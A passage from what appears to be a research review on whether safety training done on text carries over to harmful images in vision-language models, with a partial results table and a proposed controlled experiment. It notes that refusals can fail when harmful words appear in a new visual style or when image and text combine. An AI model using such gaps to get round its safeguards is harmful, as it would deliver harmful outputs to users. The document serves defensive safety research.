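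| Harmful picture to describe | Backbone's safety tuning (Xu and colleagues) | Defence success below 6%, compared with 7–89% for captions |
| Harmful picture to describe | Amplified refusal direction (D'Incà and colleagues) | Refusals up from 0–23% to 43–79% |
| Risky picture with a harmless-sounding question | Text-only preference tuning (Hu and colleagues) | 36% of the improvement from tuning with images |
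| Combined harm | Text-trained classifier (*SEA-Guard*) | Better detection, but no test of answers |

Safety training on text carries over best to images that contain harmful words, which models also refuse most readily without extra safeguards. The protection is uneven and can fail when the words appear in a new visual style. Better text training is a reasonable way to reduce harmful outputs from these images, provided that developers test it on many styles.

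Ordinary safety tuning on text carries over poorly to harmful images. The results of re-centring and TGA suggest that this is partly because of how models represent images, since both methods improved refusals without safety examples that included images. Text-only unlearning might work better than ordinary tuning, but its effect on harmful images is unknown. Xu and colleagues tested an unlearned model, which had defence success rates of 4% to 21%, and described its training as textual. However, they call the model by the name Chakraborty and colleagues used for the version trained on both images and text, so it may not have been the text-only version.

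When harm comes from the image and text together, the evidence suggests that the failure occurs when the model relates the picture to the request. Researchers have done little to measure how text-only training affects that step.

### The missing comparison

No study has trained the same VLM on the same safety lessons, once as text and once with images, and tested both versions on all these inputs. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close in one respect, using a small language model with safety built into its pretraining to supervise a VLM's training. But the VLM also trained on VLGuard's images, so any improvement could have come from either source.

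A fair test would express each harmful purpose in four ways: as typed text, as words in an image, as a harmful picture, and as a combination of harmless parts. Each version would need a closely matched harmless counterpart. Researchers could then re-centre the activations of a VLM given safety training on text and compare it with one given safety training on images. If re-centring closed most of the safety gap between typed text and the other versions, the image's effect on internal states would be the better explanation for poor transfer. If only training on image examples closed the gap, the better explanation would be a lack of multimodal safety training.
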